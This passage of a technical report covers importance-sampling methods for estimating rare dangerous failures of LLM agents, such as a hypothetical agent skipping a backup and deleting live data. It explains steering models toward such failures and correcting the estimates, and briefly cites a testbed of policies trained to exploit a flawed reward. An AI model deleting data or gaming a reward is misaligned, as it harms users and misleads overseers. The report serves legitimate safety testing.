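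Yang and colleagues used the token version of this estimator to calculate their reference probabilities. They could use one set of ordinary runs for the whole vocabulary, because the softmax gives all the next-token probabilities at once. The last column below gives the standard error that naive Monte Carlo would have had with the same runs.

| Event | Probability | Runs | First-hit standard error | Naive standard error |
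|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ThumbnailImage" within 50 tokens | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,024,000 | 0.74% | 1,570% |
| the, was, connect (in order), 10 tokens | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 512,000 | 7.2% | 125% |
| the, was, connect (any order), 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 512,000 | 9.2% | 72% |

For the single word, the first-hit estimator is as accurate as naive sampling with about 4.5 million times as many runs. For the three-word events, the factors are only about 300 and 60, because the estimator averages over just the last word and the run still has to produce the other two by chance.

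In the backup example, about 10 of 1,000 ordinary runs skip the backup, and each of them contributes 0.002. The estimate is therefore about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative standard error of 31%, compared with about 710% when counting failures directly. If the agent can also wipe both copies after making a backup, each run with a backup contributes another 10⁻⁵. The estimate then includes the double wipes that the steered proposal almost always missed, and its relative standard error is 21%.

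To compute dₖ, the tester pauses the agent just before its call, scores each listed command as a continuation, and discards it. A listed command runs only if the agent then chooses it. The list has to include the important wordings, since each missing one lowers the estimate. The sum is the probability that the agent makes the call, so it overstates the probability of damage when the call can fail. If the delete command fails with a permissions error one time in ten, the sum is too high by a factor of 1/0.9.

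A more serious limitation is that the target may decide what to do in its reasoning, before it makes the call. Suppose it almost never deletes the data unless it has already decided to in its reasoning, which happens with probability 0.002 after a skipped backup. G is then close to 1 in about two runs per 100,000 and close to 0 in the rest, so it is no better than counting failures and can be somewhat worse. Expanding the square shows that E[G²] is at most twice the expected sum of dₖ × (dₖ + dₖ₊₁ + …). Given the text before call k, the sum in parentheses has an expected value of at most 1, because it is the probability that the first dangerous call occurs at call k or later. E[G²] is therefore at most 2μ, compared with μ for naive Monte Carlo.

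Steering can help produce the rare reasoning. The tester samples runs from the proposal and multiplies each dₖ, the target's deletion probability at call k, by the importance weight of the text before that call. If the proposal skips the backup half the time and the tester uses dₖ instead of steering the deletion decision, 1,000 runs give a standard error of about 3%, compared with 6% when the tester steers both decisions and counts failures.

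### Proposals that depend on the state

Research on autonomous systems shows why the timing of a proposal's pushes matters. A push to the left topples an inverted pendulum that is leaning left but steadies one that is leaning right. Delecki and colleagues trained a neural network that takes the system's current state and outputs the mean and spread of the next random disturbance. Each disturbance multiplies the importance weight by one likelihood ratio.

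Their algorithm keeps a set of simulated runs. In each round it generates new runs from the network, and each new run replaces an old one with probability min(1, new weight/old weight). These weights include a smooth failure score, so near misses count a little. The algorithm then refits the network to the set, which gradually comes to resemble a sample of the system's natural failures.

The next table gives the average size of the error across ten tests of 50,000 runs each. The cross-entropy method used the same proposal at every step, regardless of the state, and the other baseline learned its proposal by reinforcement learning.

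| System | Failure probability | Steps | Naive Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

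The pendulum result is about as close to the reference value as could be expected, because that value came from 10 million naive runs and has a standard error of about 7%. The cross-entropy proposal pushed the pendulum in only one direction, so it found only one of the two ways to fall and its estimates were about half the true value.

On the F-16, the state-dependent proposal distorted the measured roll angle just before the controller began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. Each run involved 1,200 random numbers, but the importance weights stayed usable, probably because the network started as a copy of the natural distribution and training changed it little at moments that didn't affect the outcome.

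*Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) addresses missed failures without making the proposal depend on the state. The researchers trained a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns a complicated distribution into a simple bell-shaped one, on simulation outcomes and searched for failures in the simpler space. With the cross-entropy method, the average estimates were 46% too high for a wheeled robot, 4% too low for a racing car and 61% too low for an F-16. In the original space, the same method gave average estimates 92%, 96% and essentially 100% too low.

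These failures had probabilities of 0.4% to 0.7%, so the experiment shows better coverage rather than a reduction in the number of simulations needed. Training the F-16 flow took a million simulations, and counting the failures in that many simulations would estimate the failure probability with a relative error of about 1.5%.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) also proposes per-step weights, for robots that learn their own control policies. It describes a robot, Go2, that fails about once in 2,800 trials. The paper's estimator multiplies the weights of the steps and mixes in the original distribution so that no scenario becomes impossible.

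### Choosing the steps

An agent's proposal already depends on the state to some extent, because a language model conditions every token on the whole history. But a hidden prompt or a constant steering vector also stays active during routine steps, such as listing files or writing a summary. The tester can limit steering to the decisions that matter with an explicit rule, such as "steer only if no backup exists and the agent is about to run a command". The rule can use anything in the history, including a classifier's output, but nothing that happens later, and the tester should fix it before the estimation runs begin. Every unsteered token has a ratio of exactly 1, as do the tokens generated after a proposal hands back to the target at a set number of tokens.

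Activation steering can influence later tokens even after it stops, because software usually stores a model's internal values for earlier tokens and reuses them. If the steered values stay in that store, the ratios of the later tokens are no longer 1. The tester therefore has to recompute the stored values from the text with the unmodified target before the run continues.

Other advantages of the autonomous-systems work don't transfer to agents. The four systems Delecki and colleagues tested had states of 2 to 13 numbers, and simulating them took little enough compute to do 50,000 times. Each system also had a score, such as an angle or a distance, that measured how close a run was to failure. An agent's state includes its whole text and all its files, and usually nothing measures how close it is to deleting the wrong files.

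The ideal proposal uses g, the probability of eventual failure given the text so far. In principle, g also identifies the steps that matter. Liu and colleagues define the "propagation variance" as the variance of g after the next stretch of text, given the text before it. If this variance is zero, that stretch cannot change the risk, and steering there only adds noise. Dividing the variance by the square of the current g makes steps easier to compare, because the ideal proposal multiplies probabilities by the ratio of the new g to the old one. In the backup example, this relative variance is 99 at the backup decision, 499 at the deletion and zero elsewhere, so both decisions need steering.

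Measuring g in a real agent requires restarting it many times from the same point. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) shows that this is feasible for coding agents. Gonuguntla rebuilt half-finished runs by rerunning their recorded commands in a fresh container, and 707 of 708 reconstructions matched the original return codes exactly. Estimating g by counting failures after each restart would still take far too many runs, but first-hit sums could give a rough value when the dangerous calls are known.

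### A 40-step example

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps of 50 tokens each, and it can destroy data only at step 30. The target model does so with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the steered model with probability 0.2. Wherever steering is active, it also shifts a 50–50 choice of wording at each token to about 55–45, a chi-square divergence of 0.01 per token.

| Where the tester steers | Second moment of the weight among failures (1 + χ²) | Runs for a 10% standard error |
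|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (naive Monte Carlo) | 1 | 5 million |
| All 40 steps | 4.4 × 10⁸ | 220 billion |
| All 40 steps, weight stops after step 30 | 3.0 × 10⁶ | 1.5 billion |
| Step 30 only | 1.6 | 720 |
| Only the token that chooses the call | 1 | 400 |

Under the less strict KL criterion, steering everywhere needs about 105,000 runs, or 8,700 if the weight stops after step 30, compared with 50,000 for naive Monte Carlo. Steering at the right step is still better by a factor of more than a thousand.

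The tester may not know the right step. If the same total risk is spread evenly over all 40 steps, steering only step 30 will usually give an estimate 40 times too low. A better approach is to choose one step at random in each run and steer only there. Let wₖ be the target's probability of the text at step k divided by the steered model's. Averaging over the 40 possible choices gives the weight

w(τ) = 40 / (1/w₁ + 1/w₂ + … + 1/w₄₀)

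This is the harmonic mean of the single-step ratios. A failure at any step then gets a weight near 10⁻⁴, and reaching a 10% standard error again takes about 720 runs. The tester doesn't need to know where the failure happens, as long as one decision is enough to cause it.

If a failure requires two decisions, steering only one leaves the other rare. In the backup example, the failure rate is 20% when both decisions are steered but 0.4% when only the deletion is, so reaching a 10% relative standard error takes about 25,000 runs instead of 400. Two steps picked at random from 40 could be any of 780 pairs, so most runs would steer at least one wrong step.

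### Reweighting experiments with agents

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have steered a tool-using agent toward a rare failure and reweighted its runs. The closest work estimates average performance from existing logs.

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) studied a health coach that could search the web, run code and send email. They reduced each turn to a choice of tool (or none) and of a concise or detailed style. With only eight possible actions, at most 0.29% of the ratios reached their cap of 50. But they had to estimate the original policy's probabilities with fitted classifiers, and they evaluated each turn separately instead of multiplying ratios over a conversation.

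The results were imprecise because the experiment had only seven users and 280 rated turns. Always using a tool scored 0.304 and never using one scored 0.044, but their 95% intervals overlapped. The importance ratios for individual actions were manageable, though the experiment didn't test them on long runs or rare events.

Importance weights can be unstable even when the action space is small. The LessWrong post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* computed exact ratios for a small language model that chose among 156 words in a guessing game, using logs from a faithful policy. For a policy that had drifted harmlessly, the reweighted score was 0.397, in line with direct measurements of 0.385 to 0.401. For every policy trained to exploit a flawed reward, the effective sample size as a fraction of the sample was 0.00. Games lasted only a few turns, so this collapse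 came from differences in the words chosen, not from accumulated wording noise. The experiment used one training seed and no tools.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoided importance weights, which they considered impractical over many turns. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, they trained a model of the environment and simulated the new agent inside it. They report that this method ranked agents better than classic off-policy estimators did. For a rare failure, though, the simulated environment would have to be accurate in situations that the logs almost never contain.

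Gonuguntla did no reweighting either, but her data suggest that importance weights could collapse quickly between different models. In about 180 runs, she switched the coding agent from one Qwen3 model to another roughly 30% of the way through, and the next command differed from the original in 74% to 77% of them. She argues that multiplying the ratios over 50 steps would leave almost no effective sample. That is plausible for two separate models, but she counted any change in the command string as a difference, even when the effect was the same. A steered copy that differs from the target at one step should keep a much larger effective sample, though nobody seems to have tested this on a real agent.

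## Chat templates, tool outputs and the accuracy of logged probabilities

To calculate a weight, the tester needs two log-probabilities for every token the agent generated, but an agent's log often contains messages instead of tokens. Between calls, the software may decode the model's tokens into text, parse the text, reformat it and encode it again. A small mistake in undoing those steps can change a weight by orders of magnitude. Most measurements of these errors come from reinforcement learning, which uses the same probability ratio when one program generates text and another computes the training update.

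### Which tokens belong in the ratio

A chat template is a small program that turns a list of messages into one string, with markers that show who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) prints token IDs for Qwen2.5, and its examples together form one short run. A user asks what 2 + 2 is, the model calls a calculator, the calculator returns 4 and the model answers "4."

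| Part of the run | Tokens | Source | In the ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool descriptions and question, with their markers | varies | Tester, user and template | No |
| Marker and label that open the model's turn | 3 | Template | No |
| Tool call, including its opening and closing markers | 20 | Model | Yes |
| End-of-turn marker | 1 | Model | Yes |
| Newline after that marker | 1 | Template | No |
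| The calculator's result | 1 | Tool | No |
| Text around the result, and the opening of the model's next turn | 17 | Template | No |
| Answer | 2 | Model | Yes |
| End-of-turn marker | 1 | Model | Yes |

The weight of this run is a product of 24 ratios. The other tokens are context that both models received as input but neither generated. The digit 4 appears twice as the same token, but only the one in the model's answer counts. A token's ID therefore doesn't show whether to include it, so the tester should record a mask (a yes-or-no label for each token) during the run. Hugging Face notes that recovering the labels afterwards takes a separate parser for each model family. *VerlTool* (2025), a training system for agents that use tools, also separates action tokens from observation tokens and masks out the observations.

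An end-of-turn marker looks like formatting, but the importance weight should include its probability, which is the chance that the model stops there instead of writing more. The weight should also include the marker that opens a tool call, because it determines whether the model starts a call. If the target opens a delete call with probability 0.01 and otherwise asks the user for confirmation, and the proposal opens one with probability 0.5, leaving out the marker makes the weight 50 times too large for a run that opens the call.

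LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) explains that GLM-4.7 ends its turn by generating the marker that opens the next speaker's turn. If the next message comes from a different speaker than the marker names, the software has to overwrite the marker, and LMSYS leaves that position out of the training loss. A failure estimate still needs the importance ratio for the marker the model generated, but not for the replacement, which is context. If a run hits its length limit, the model has generated no end-of-turn marker to score, and any marker the software adds afterwards is also context.

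Scoring a tool's output as if the model had written it can be a serious error. Suppose the proposal's hidden prompt names the directory that holds the live data, and a file listing later returns that name. The proposal might assign the name a probability of 0.4, while the target assigns it 0.0004. The server would have returned the same listing to either model, so the correct ratio for the name is 1. Including the name multiplies the weight by 0.001 and makes the estimate a thousand times too low.

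More runs would not reduce this error. The ratios for generated tokens average 1 because those tokens were sampled from the proposal, but a tool's output was not, so its ratios need not average 1. The error can be much larger for long outputs. If the two models' log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.01 per token over a 2,000-token log file, the weight changes by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

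### Rebuilding the context for each call

Before scoring a run with the target, the tester must replace the proposal's system prompt with the target's. If the tester steered the model with a prompt and forgets this step, the numerator and denominator of each weight are the same, so every weight is 1. The estimate for the backup agent is then 0.2, its failure rate in the steered runs, instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

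Deleting the hidden prompt may not be enough, because the chat template may insert a default system prompt. Qwen2.5's template does this in one of Hugging Face's examples, where the message list has no system prompt but the printed tokens include one. The tester has to put in the exact system prompt from deployment, including its tool descriptions.

The rest of the context can change between calls because the program that runs the agent, called the harness, usually builds a new prompt for each call. LMSYS explains that the default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove all reasoning from before the last user message. Some harnesses send terminal output to the model as user messages, so these templates remove the earlier reasoning whenever new output arrives.

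This makes it unreliable to score the finished transcript in one pass. If the tester renders the transcript with the template, the earlier reasoning is missing, so the weight omits its ratios. If the tester instead joins all the generated text, the later actions are scored conditional on reasoning that the model could no longer see when it chose them.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a run as a series of separate calls, each with its exact prompt and response tokens. The tester can then score each response after its own prompt, changing only the hidden part, and add up the log-ratios from all the calls. Scoring the calls separately takes extra computing because the long stretches of text they share are processed repeatedly. Two calls can share one scoring pass only if the second prompt begins with the exact tokens of the first prompt and response. In the paper's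 coding-agent training, only 36% of runs on average could be merged into a single sequence.

Reinforcement-learning developers often change the template so that the whole run stays in one sequence. LMSYS, for example, supplies templates that keep old reasoning. Hugging Face checked 19 model families and found one template, Qwen3's, that altered earlier text when a tool result arrived. Qwen3's template inserts an empty reasoning block into the last turn and removes it once another message follows. A one-line change prevents this. Someone testing a deployed agent shouldn't make such changes unless the deployed agent has them too, because a model that can still read its old reasoning may have a different failure probability.

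Harnesses for long tasks often replace old turns with a summary when the context is nearly full. If the steered model writes the summary, the summary's tokens are generated tokens and belong in the ratio. So do the tokens of the turns that the summary replaced, even though they are no longer in the model's context. If the unmodified target writes the summary in both steered and unsteered runs, the summary counts as part of the environment. The same rule applies to a subagent, a second copy of the model that the agent assigns part of the task.

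For training, Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last such rewrite as a fixed prompt and learning only from the tokens after it. This doesn't work for a failure estimate, because the weight would omit the ratios for every decision made before the rewrite. Leaving out hidden reasoning also drops ratios from the weight.

The hidden prompt can also change when the summary happens. If the harness writes a summary at a fixed context length, a 500-token hidden prompt makes the proposal reach that length sooner than the target would, so the environment no longer works the same way for both models. The tester can avoid this by leaving the hidden prompt out of the token count.

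### Text that returns as different tokens

Several token sequences can spell the same text, so encoding a model's output again may produce different tokens from the ones it generated. This is called retokenization drift. In an example from He et al., a model generates "having" as "h" and "aving", but the software may encode the same word as "hav" and "ing".

Drift causes the largest errors when the tester divides the target's probability of the re-encoded tokens by the proposal's logged probability of the original ones. Suppose both models would write a word as one token with probability 0.5 and as two tokens with probability 0.0001. If the proposal writes it as two tokens and re-encoding merges them into one, the correct ratio is 1, but the mixed calculation gives 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000. In the backup example, this would raise a failure's weight from 10⁻⁴ to 0.5. That one run would add 0.0005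 to the estimate from 1,000 runs, which is 25 times the true failure probability.

Re-encoding the text for both models avoids the mixture. The resulting ratio is still for a token sequence that the proposal didn't generate, but the error is small if both models split words in unusual ways about equally often.

*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) measured how often drift occurs. Dong and Qin drew 2,048 answers from each of four models in three settings, then decoded and re-encoded them. The highest rate was for Qwen2.5-0.5B answering school maths problems in chat format, where 5.2% of the answers came back as different tokens. For the other three models, the rate never exceeded 0.39%. At most 0.08% of all tokens changed in any setting, but at that rate a 5,000-token agent run would contain about four changed tokens.

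The text of tool calls is more easily changed because the software parses the calls and writes them out again. In an example from LMSYS, the model writes a call without spaces, and the template later adds a space after every comma and colon. The Agent Lightning team warns in *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the blog of the inference program vLLM, that a parser may even correct the model's invalid syntax. Parsing and rewriting changed the text of all nine tool calls that Dong and Qin constructed. Reapplying a chat template changed the text in four of six constructed conversations. These examples don't show how often the text changes in practice.

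Re-encoding can also merge the end of the model's text and the start of a tool's result into a single token. When Dong and Qin encoded the two together, the tokens changed at 19 of 8,564 boundaries. Each time, the equals sign that ended the model's text merged with the first character of the tool's result. No mask can label such a token correctly, because it contains text from both.

The remedy is to save the original token IDs. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return them for both the prompt and the response. The server that *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes saves them along with the log-probabilities and, where relevant, the model's internal routing choices. *AT²PO* (2026) traced a problem in training a search agent mainly to this drift and switched to keeping the original IDs. Importance weighting can't repair the drift afterwards, because a token-level ratio requires both probabilities to be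 for the same token.

If the deployed harness re-encodes text between calls, the tester needs both the original tokens, which are the response to one call, and the re-encoded tokens, which are part of the next call's prompt. He et al. point out that some training systems put the original tokens back into the later prompt. The next response is then scored after a prompt that the model never received.

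### Temperature, truncation and grammars

The logged probability must be the one the software used to draw the token. vLLM's *v1 guide* says that, by default, the program returns log-probabilities from before temperature and truncation are applied. The "processed_logprobs" setting returns the values from afterwards.

Suppose the deployed backup agent runs at temperature 0.5 and makes each of its two decisions with a single yes-or-no token. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescales them to sum to 1. An unadjusted 0.01 chance of skipping the backup becomes about 0.0001, and an unadjusted 0.002 chance of deleting the data becomes about 0.000004. The true failure probability is therefore about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A tester who uses the unadjusted values for the target gets 2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 50,000 times too high.

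The tester usually can't convert the logged values to the target's temperature later, because rescaling requires the scores of every token in the vocabulary, not just the chosen one. The scoring program therefore has to apply the temperature itself, along with any truncation, which can make a weight exactly zero.

Many harnesses also force tool calls to follow a grammar. At each step, the software removes every token that would make the call invalid and rescales the remaining probabilities. If the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.1 under the target and 0.9 under the proposal, using the probabilities from before rescaling makes the ratio at that token nine times too small. Where the grammar allows only one token, such as a closing bracket, both models give it probability 1 after rescaling, so the ratio is 1. The allowed set depends only on the grammar and the text of the call so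 far, so the tester can apply the same set when scoring with either model.

### Same tokens, different probabilities

Two programs can compute different probabilities for the same tokens even when they load identical model weights. A consistent log-probability error of 0.001 nats (natural-log units) per token is too small to notice on any one token, but it adds up to 5 nats over 5,000 tokens. The importance weight of the whole run is then too large or too small by a factor of e⁵, or about 150.

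Much of the error comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Inference servers process several requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which identified this as the main reason the same prompt can give different answers even with greedy sampling. The size of the rounding error also depends on the number format. The next number above 1 is 1.0078 in BF16, the usual format for training, and 1.00098 in FP16 (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*).

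Rounding has larger effects in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts". If two experts are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model uses. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated about 20 million tokens with one program and scored them with another. For 94% of tokens, the two programs chose a different expert in at least one layer.

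They also estimated the KL divergence between the two programs, shown here as an average loss of log-probability. The last two columns extend their estimates to a 5,000-token run.

| Model | Loss per token (nats) | Loss over 5,000 tokens | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (no experts) | 0.00064 | 3.2 | 25 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (experts) | 0.0015 | 7.7 | 2,200 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same experts in both programs | 0.00075 | 3.8 | 43 |

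A KL divergence can't be negative, so these errors add up in one direction over a long run. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) found that this numerical discrepancy stays roughly constant during training.

The two programs' probabilities can differ far more on a few tokens than they do on average. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens with a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured an average squared ratio of about 23 for a single token on a mixture-of-experts model after training, compared with 1.01 for the 55–45 word choices in the earlier example. Rare extreme tokens account for most of that figure, but one of them is enough to make a run's weight unusable.

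An error in the denominator is worse than one in the numerator. The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that the denominator is the probability with which the proposal actually drew each token. If the tester recomputes it in another program, the average weight may not be 1, so the tester should use the value logged during generation. Thinking Machines' *Importance Sampling*, a page of documentation for its training service, also computes the ratio from log-probabilities recorded while sampling.

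When a different program computes only the numerator, the estimate is still unbiased for the model as that program runs it, which may differ slightly from the model that users get. Qi and colleagues describe a similar "deployment gap" in training, where developers optimise the model in one program and deploy it in another.

Yao and colleagues introduced truncated importance sampling, which caps each token's ratio, to deal with the mismatch during training. Other researchers have since capped the ratio of the whole response. Capping the weights biases a failure estimate downward, so it is better to remove the mismatch than to limit its effects.

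One way to reduce the mismatch in logged probabilities is to use a more precise number format. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. *Relax* (2026) reports that the average absolute gap per token on Qwen3-4B fell from 0.0122 nats in BF16 to 0.0016 in FP16. If those errors were independent and normally distributed with mean zero, an importance weight over 5,000 tokens would typically be off by a factor of about 3 in BF16 and by about 15% in FP16. But if the deployed model runs in BF16, testing it in FP16 slightly changes the target policy.

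The last row of the table comes from another method, which records the experts the model used during generation and forces the scoring program to use the same ones. This works in training because the generation and scoring programs run nearly the same model on the same text. It is unsuitable for the numerator of a failure weight because the target has a different prompt or different activations from the proposal and might use other experts. Forcing the proposal's experts on the target would therefore give the probabilities of a model other than the one deployed.

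The most thorough solution is to make both programs do the same arithmetic in the same order. Batch-invariant software does this at any batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to an inference program. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes checking every operation in two programs until their results matched to the last bit.

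*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether the mismatch matters by comparing an ordinary inference program with one that exactly matches the training program. With the ordinary program, the reward of a mixture-of-experts model reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With the matching program, it rose to 0.753. Keeping the arithmetic in a fixed order makes the software slower, but a failure estimate needs far fewer runs than training does, so the slowdown should be easier to accept.

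### Scoring the target against itself

Before steering anything, the tester can check the whole procedure by using the target policy as the proposal. Every importance weight should then be 1.

1. Run the unmodified target through the proposal's code, with the steering strength set to zero or the target's own prompt in place of the hidden one. Use realistic tasks with tool calls, long outputs and summaries.
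2. For each call, save the prompt tokens, the response tokens and the log-probabilities from generation.
3. Score the responses with the program that will later compute the numerators.
4. Subtract the logged values from the new ones and add up the differences over each run. Every total should be zero.

The tester should check each weight, not just the average. When two programs produce different numbers, the weights can still average 1 because large and small ones balance.

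With exactly matching software, the totals should be exactly zero. Otherwise the tester has to choose a tolerance. A total of 0.1 nats changes a weight by about 10%, and over 5,000 tokens that allows a consistent error of only 0.00002 nats per token. If a total is too large, the positions of the differences help to identify the cause:

| Where the differences appear | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| From one turn onward | Removed reasoning, a missing summary or an altered template |
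| Mainly inside tool calls | Rewritten calls, or a grammar missing from the scoring |
| Wherever the model was uncertain, in proportion to the uncertainty | Wrong temperature |
| Small and scattered everywhere | Rounding or batch size |
| Very large on a few tokens | Different experts, or changed tokens |

Some errors pass this test because they affect both sides equally. Forgetting to replace the system prompt still gives weights of 1 here, because the two prompts are identical. Scoring tool outputs with both models, or leaving out some generated tokens, also gives weights of 1.

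To catch these errors, the tester can use a harmless prompt to change how often the target does something common. Suppose the target lists the files before acting in 30% of ordinary runs, and the harmless prompt raises this to 60%. Reweighting the prompted runs should bring the estimate back to 30%, a figure the tester can confirm with a few hundred ordinary runs. This check needs short tasks, because in long ones the noise in the weights could hide the error.

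## When the target's log-probabilities are unavailable

Computing an importance weight requires the target's probability of text sampled from the proposal. A tester who has the target model's parameters can compute this probability, but most outsiders can reach the strongest models only through a company's API. In late 2026 these APIs return few log-probabilities or none. Some substitutes for the missing log-probabilities work in special cases, and others give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

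### What the companies return

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning is off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with reasoning off, so they never return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, but an agent may fail at a different rate without reasoning, so their log-probabilities are useful only if the deployed agent also runs with reasoning off.

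Even when OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities, they don't cover an agent's whole run. The API's reference page, *Create a model response*, lists them only for the text of the model's messages. Entries for computer actions, such as clicks and keypresses, have no field for them, and reasoning tokens are returned only in encrypted form. These action and reasoning tokens often determine whether an agent fails.

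Google started returning log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but has since stopped for newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum that the feature still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Someone replied that this was intended and that 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities. LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, got a similar answer about Google's newer API, which has no log-probability fields.

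| Models | Log-probabilities returned |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Message text only, with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.x | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chosen token and top alternatives |

The option in the last row is becoming unavailable to new users, because Google limited the 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026. The forum replies don't cover Gemini 4 Argon, which came out in October. Anthropic's API had no option for log-probabilities as of 2025.

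### Scoring text that another model wrote

To weight the failures in the proposal's transcripts, a tester needs an API that accepts a finished transcript and returns the target's log-probabilities for it. OpenAI's early text-completion API could do this. An API that returns log-probabilities only for the tokens its model generates is not enough, because the target's own outputs almost never include the failure.

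A slow workaround is possible if the API lets developers write the beginning of the model's reply. The tester supplies the first part of the proposal's text, requests one more token along with its most likely alternatives, and looks for the proposal's actual next token in that list. Each token needs its own request, so a 2,000-token run takes 2,000 requests. Gemini 3.6 Flash doesn't allow this. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, any request that ends with a model turn returns an error, and Google tells developers who move to its newer Flash models to remove such turns.

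The list of alternatives is also short, with at most 20 entries in OpenAI's case, and the tokens that lead to a rare failure are often too unlikely to be on it. The tester knows only that a missing token is no more probable than the last token listed. Using that upper bound as the token's probability makes the weight too large. If the target would choose "delete" with probability 0.0001 and the last token listed has probability 0.002, this substitution alone makes the weight 20 times too large.

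The alternative tokens the API lists are more useful for the first-hit estimator, which runs the target itself and adds up the probability of a dangerous call at each step. If a single token names the tool and the agent chooses among only a few tools, the dangerous one may well be on the list even at a probability of 0.002. The API returns log-probabilities only for message text, so the agent has to run with its reasoning off and write its calls as message text, and few deployed agents are likely to do both.

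### An open-weight stand-in

A tester might compute the weights from an open-weight model that stands in for the target. The weighted estimate is then unbiased for the stand-in's failure probability instead of the target's, whichever model generated the runs. If the stand-in skips the backup with probability 0.02 and then deletes the data with probability 0.01, more runs bring the estimate closer to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the target's true rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

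The rate of the same behavior can differ between models by far more than a factor of ten. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often ten open-weight models, given prompts from the same artificial distribution, would generate at least 20,000 tokens. The estimates range from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

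Training the stand-in to imitate the target makes their ordinary behaviour more alike but does little to match their rates of rare failures. Ten thousand transcripts of the backup agent contain 0.2 failures on average, so they provide almost no evidence of whether the agent deletes the data once in 50,000 runs or once in 5 million. A stand-in is still useful for finding prompts that cause failures, which the tester can then try on the target.

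### A classifier that estimates the ratio

Another approach learns the ratio from examples. The tester collects equal numbers of runs from the target and the proposal and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If D(τ) is the classifier's probability that a run came from the target, the best possible classifier has

D(τ) = P(τ) / [P(τ) + Q(τ)], so P(τ)/Q(τ) = D(τ) / [1 − D(τ)]

Estimating the ratio with a classifier requires no log-probabilities, and the environment's unknown probabilities cancel automatically. If the classifier is given only the tool calls and responses, it estimates the action-level ratio directly. This removes the noise caused by differences in wording and accounts for hidden reasoning without anyone having to read it.

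The classifier's training data contains almost no failures from the target. With 10,000 runs of the backup agent from each model, the proposal fails about 2,000 times, and there is an 82% chance that the target never fails. If it never fails, every failure in the training data is labelled "proposal", so a classifier that fits the data perfectly gives failures a ratio of zero, and the estimate is zero.

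A common precaution is to pretend that each group contained one extra run from each model. The ratio for failures becomes 1/2,001 and the estimate becomes about 10⁻⁴, which is five times too high. That estimate comes entirely from the imaginary run, and adding a tenth of a run instead would have given about 10⁻⁵.

No amount of care fixes this. If the classifier treats all failures alike, its ratio is the share of target runs that failed divided by the share of proposal runs that failed. Multiplying this ratio by the proposal's failure rate cancels the denominator, so the estimate is just the share of target runs that failed. This is the naive Monte Carlo estimate, and the 10,000 extra runs and the classifier do not improve it.

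A classifier can do better only by extrapolating. For example, it might estimate how often the target would delete important files from how often it deletes temporary ones. The estimate could be decent, but the tester has no target failures to check it against. Training a series of classifiers on models steered by progressively smaller amounts doesn't help, because the last classifier still has to compare a steered model with the target.

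### Restarting the target at a decision

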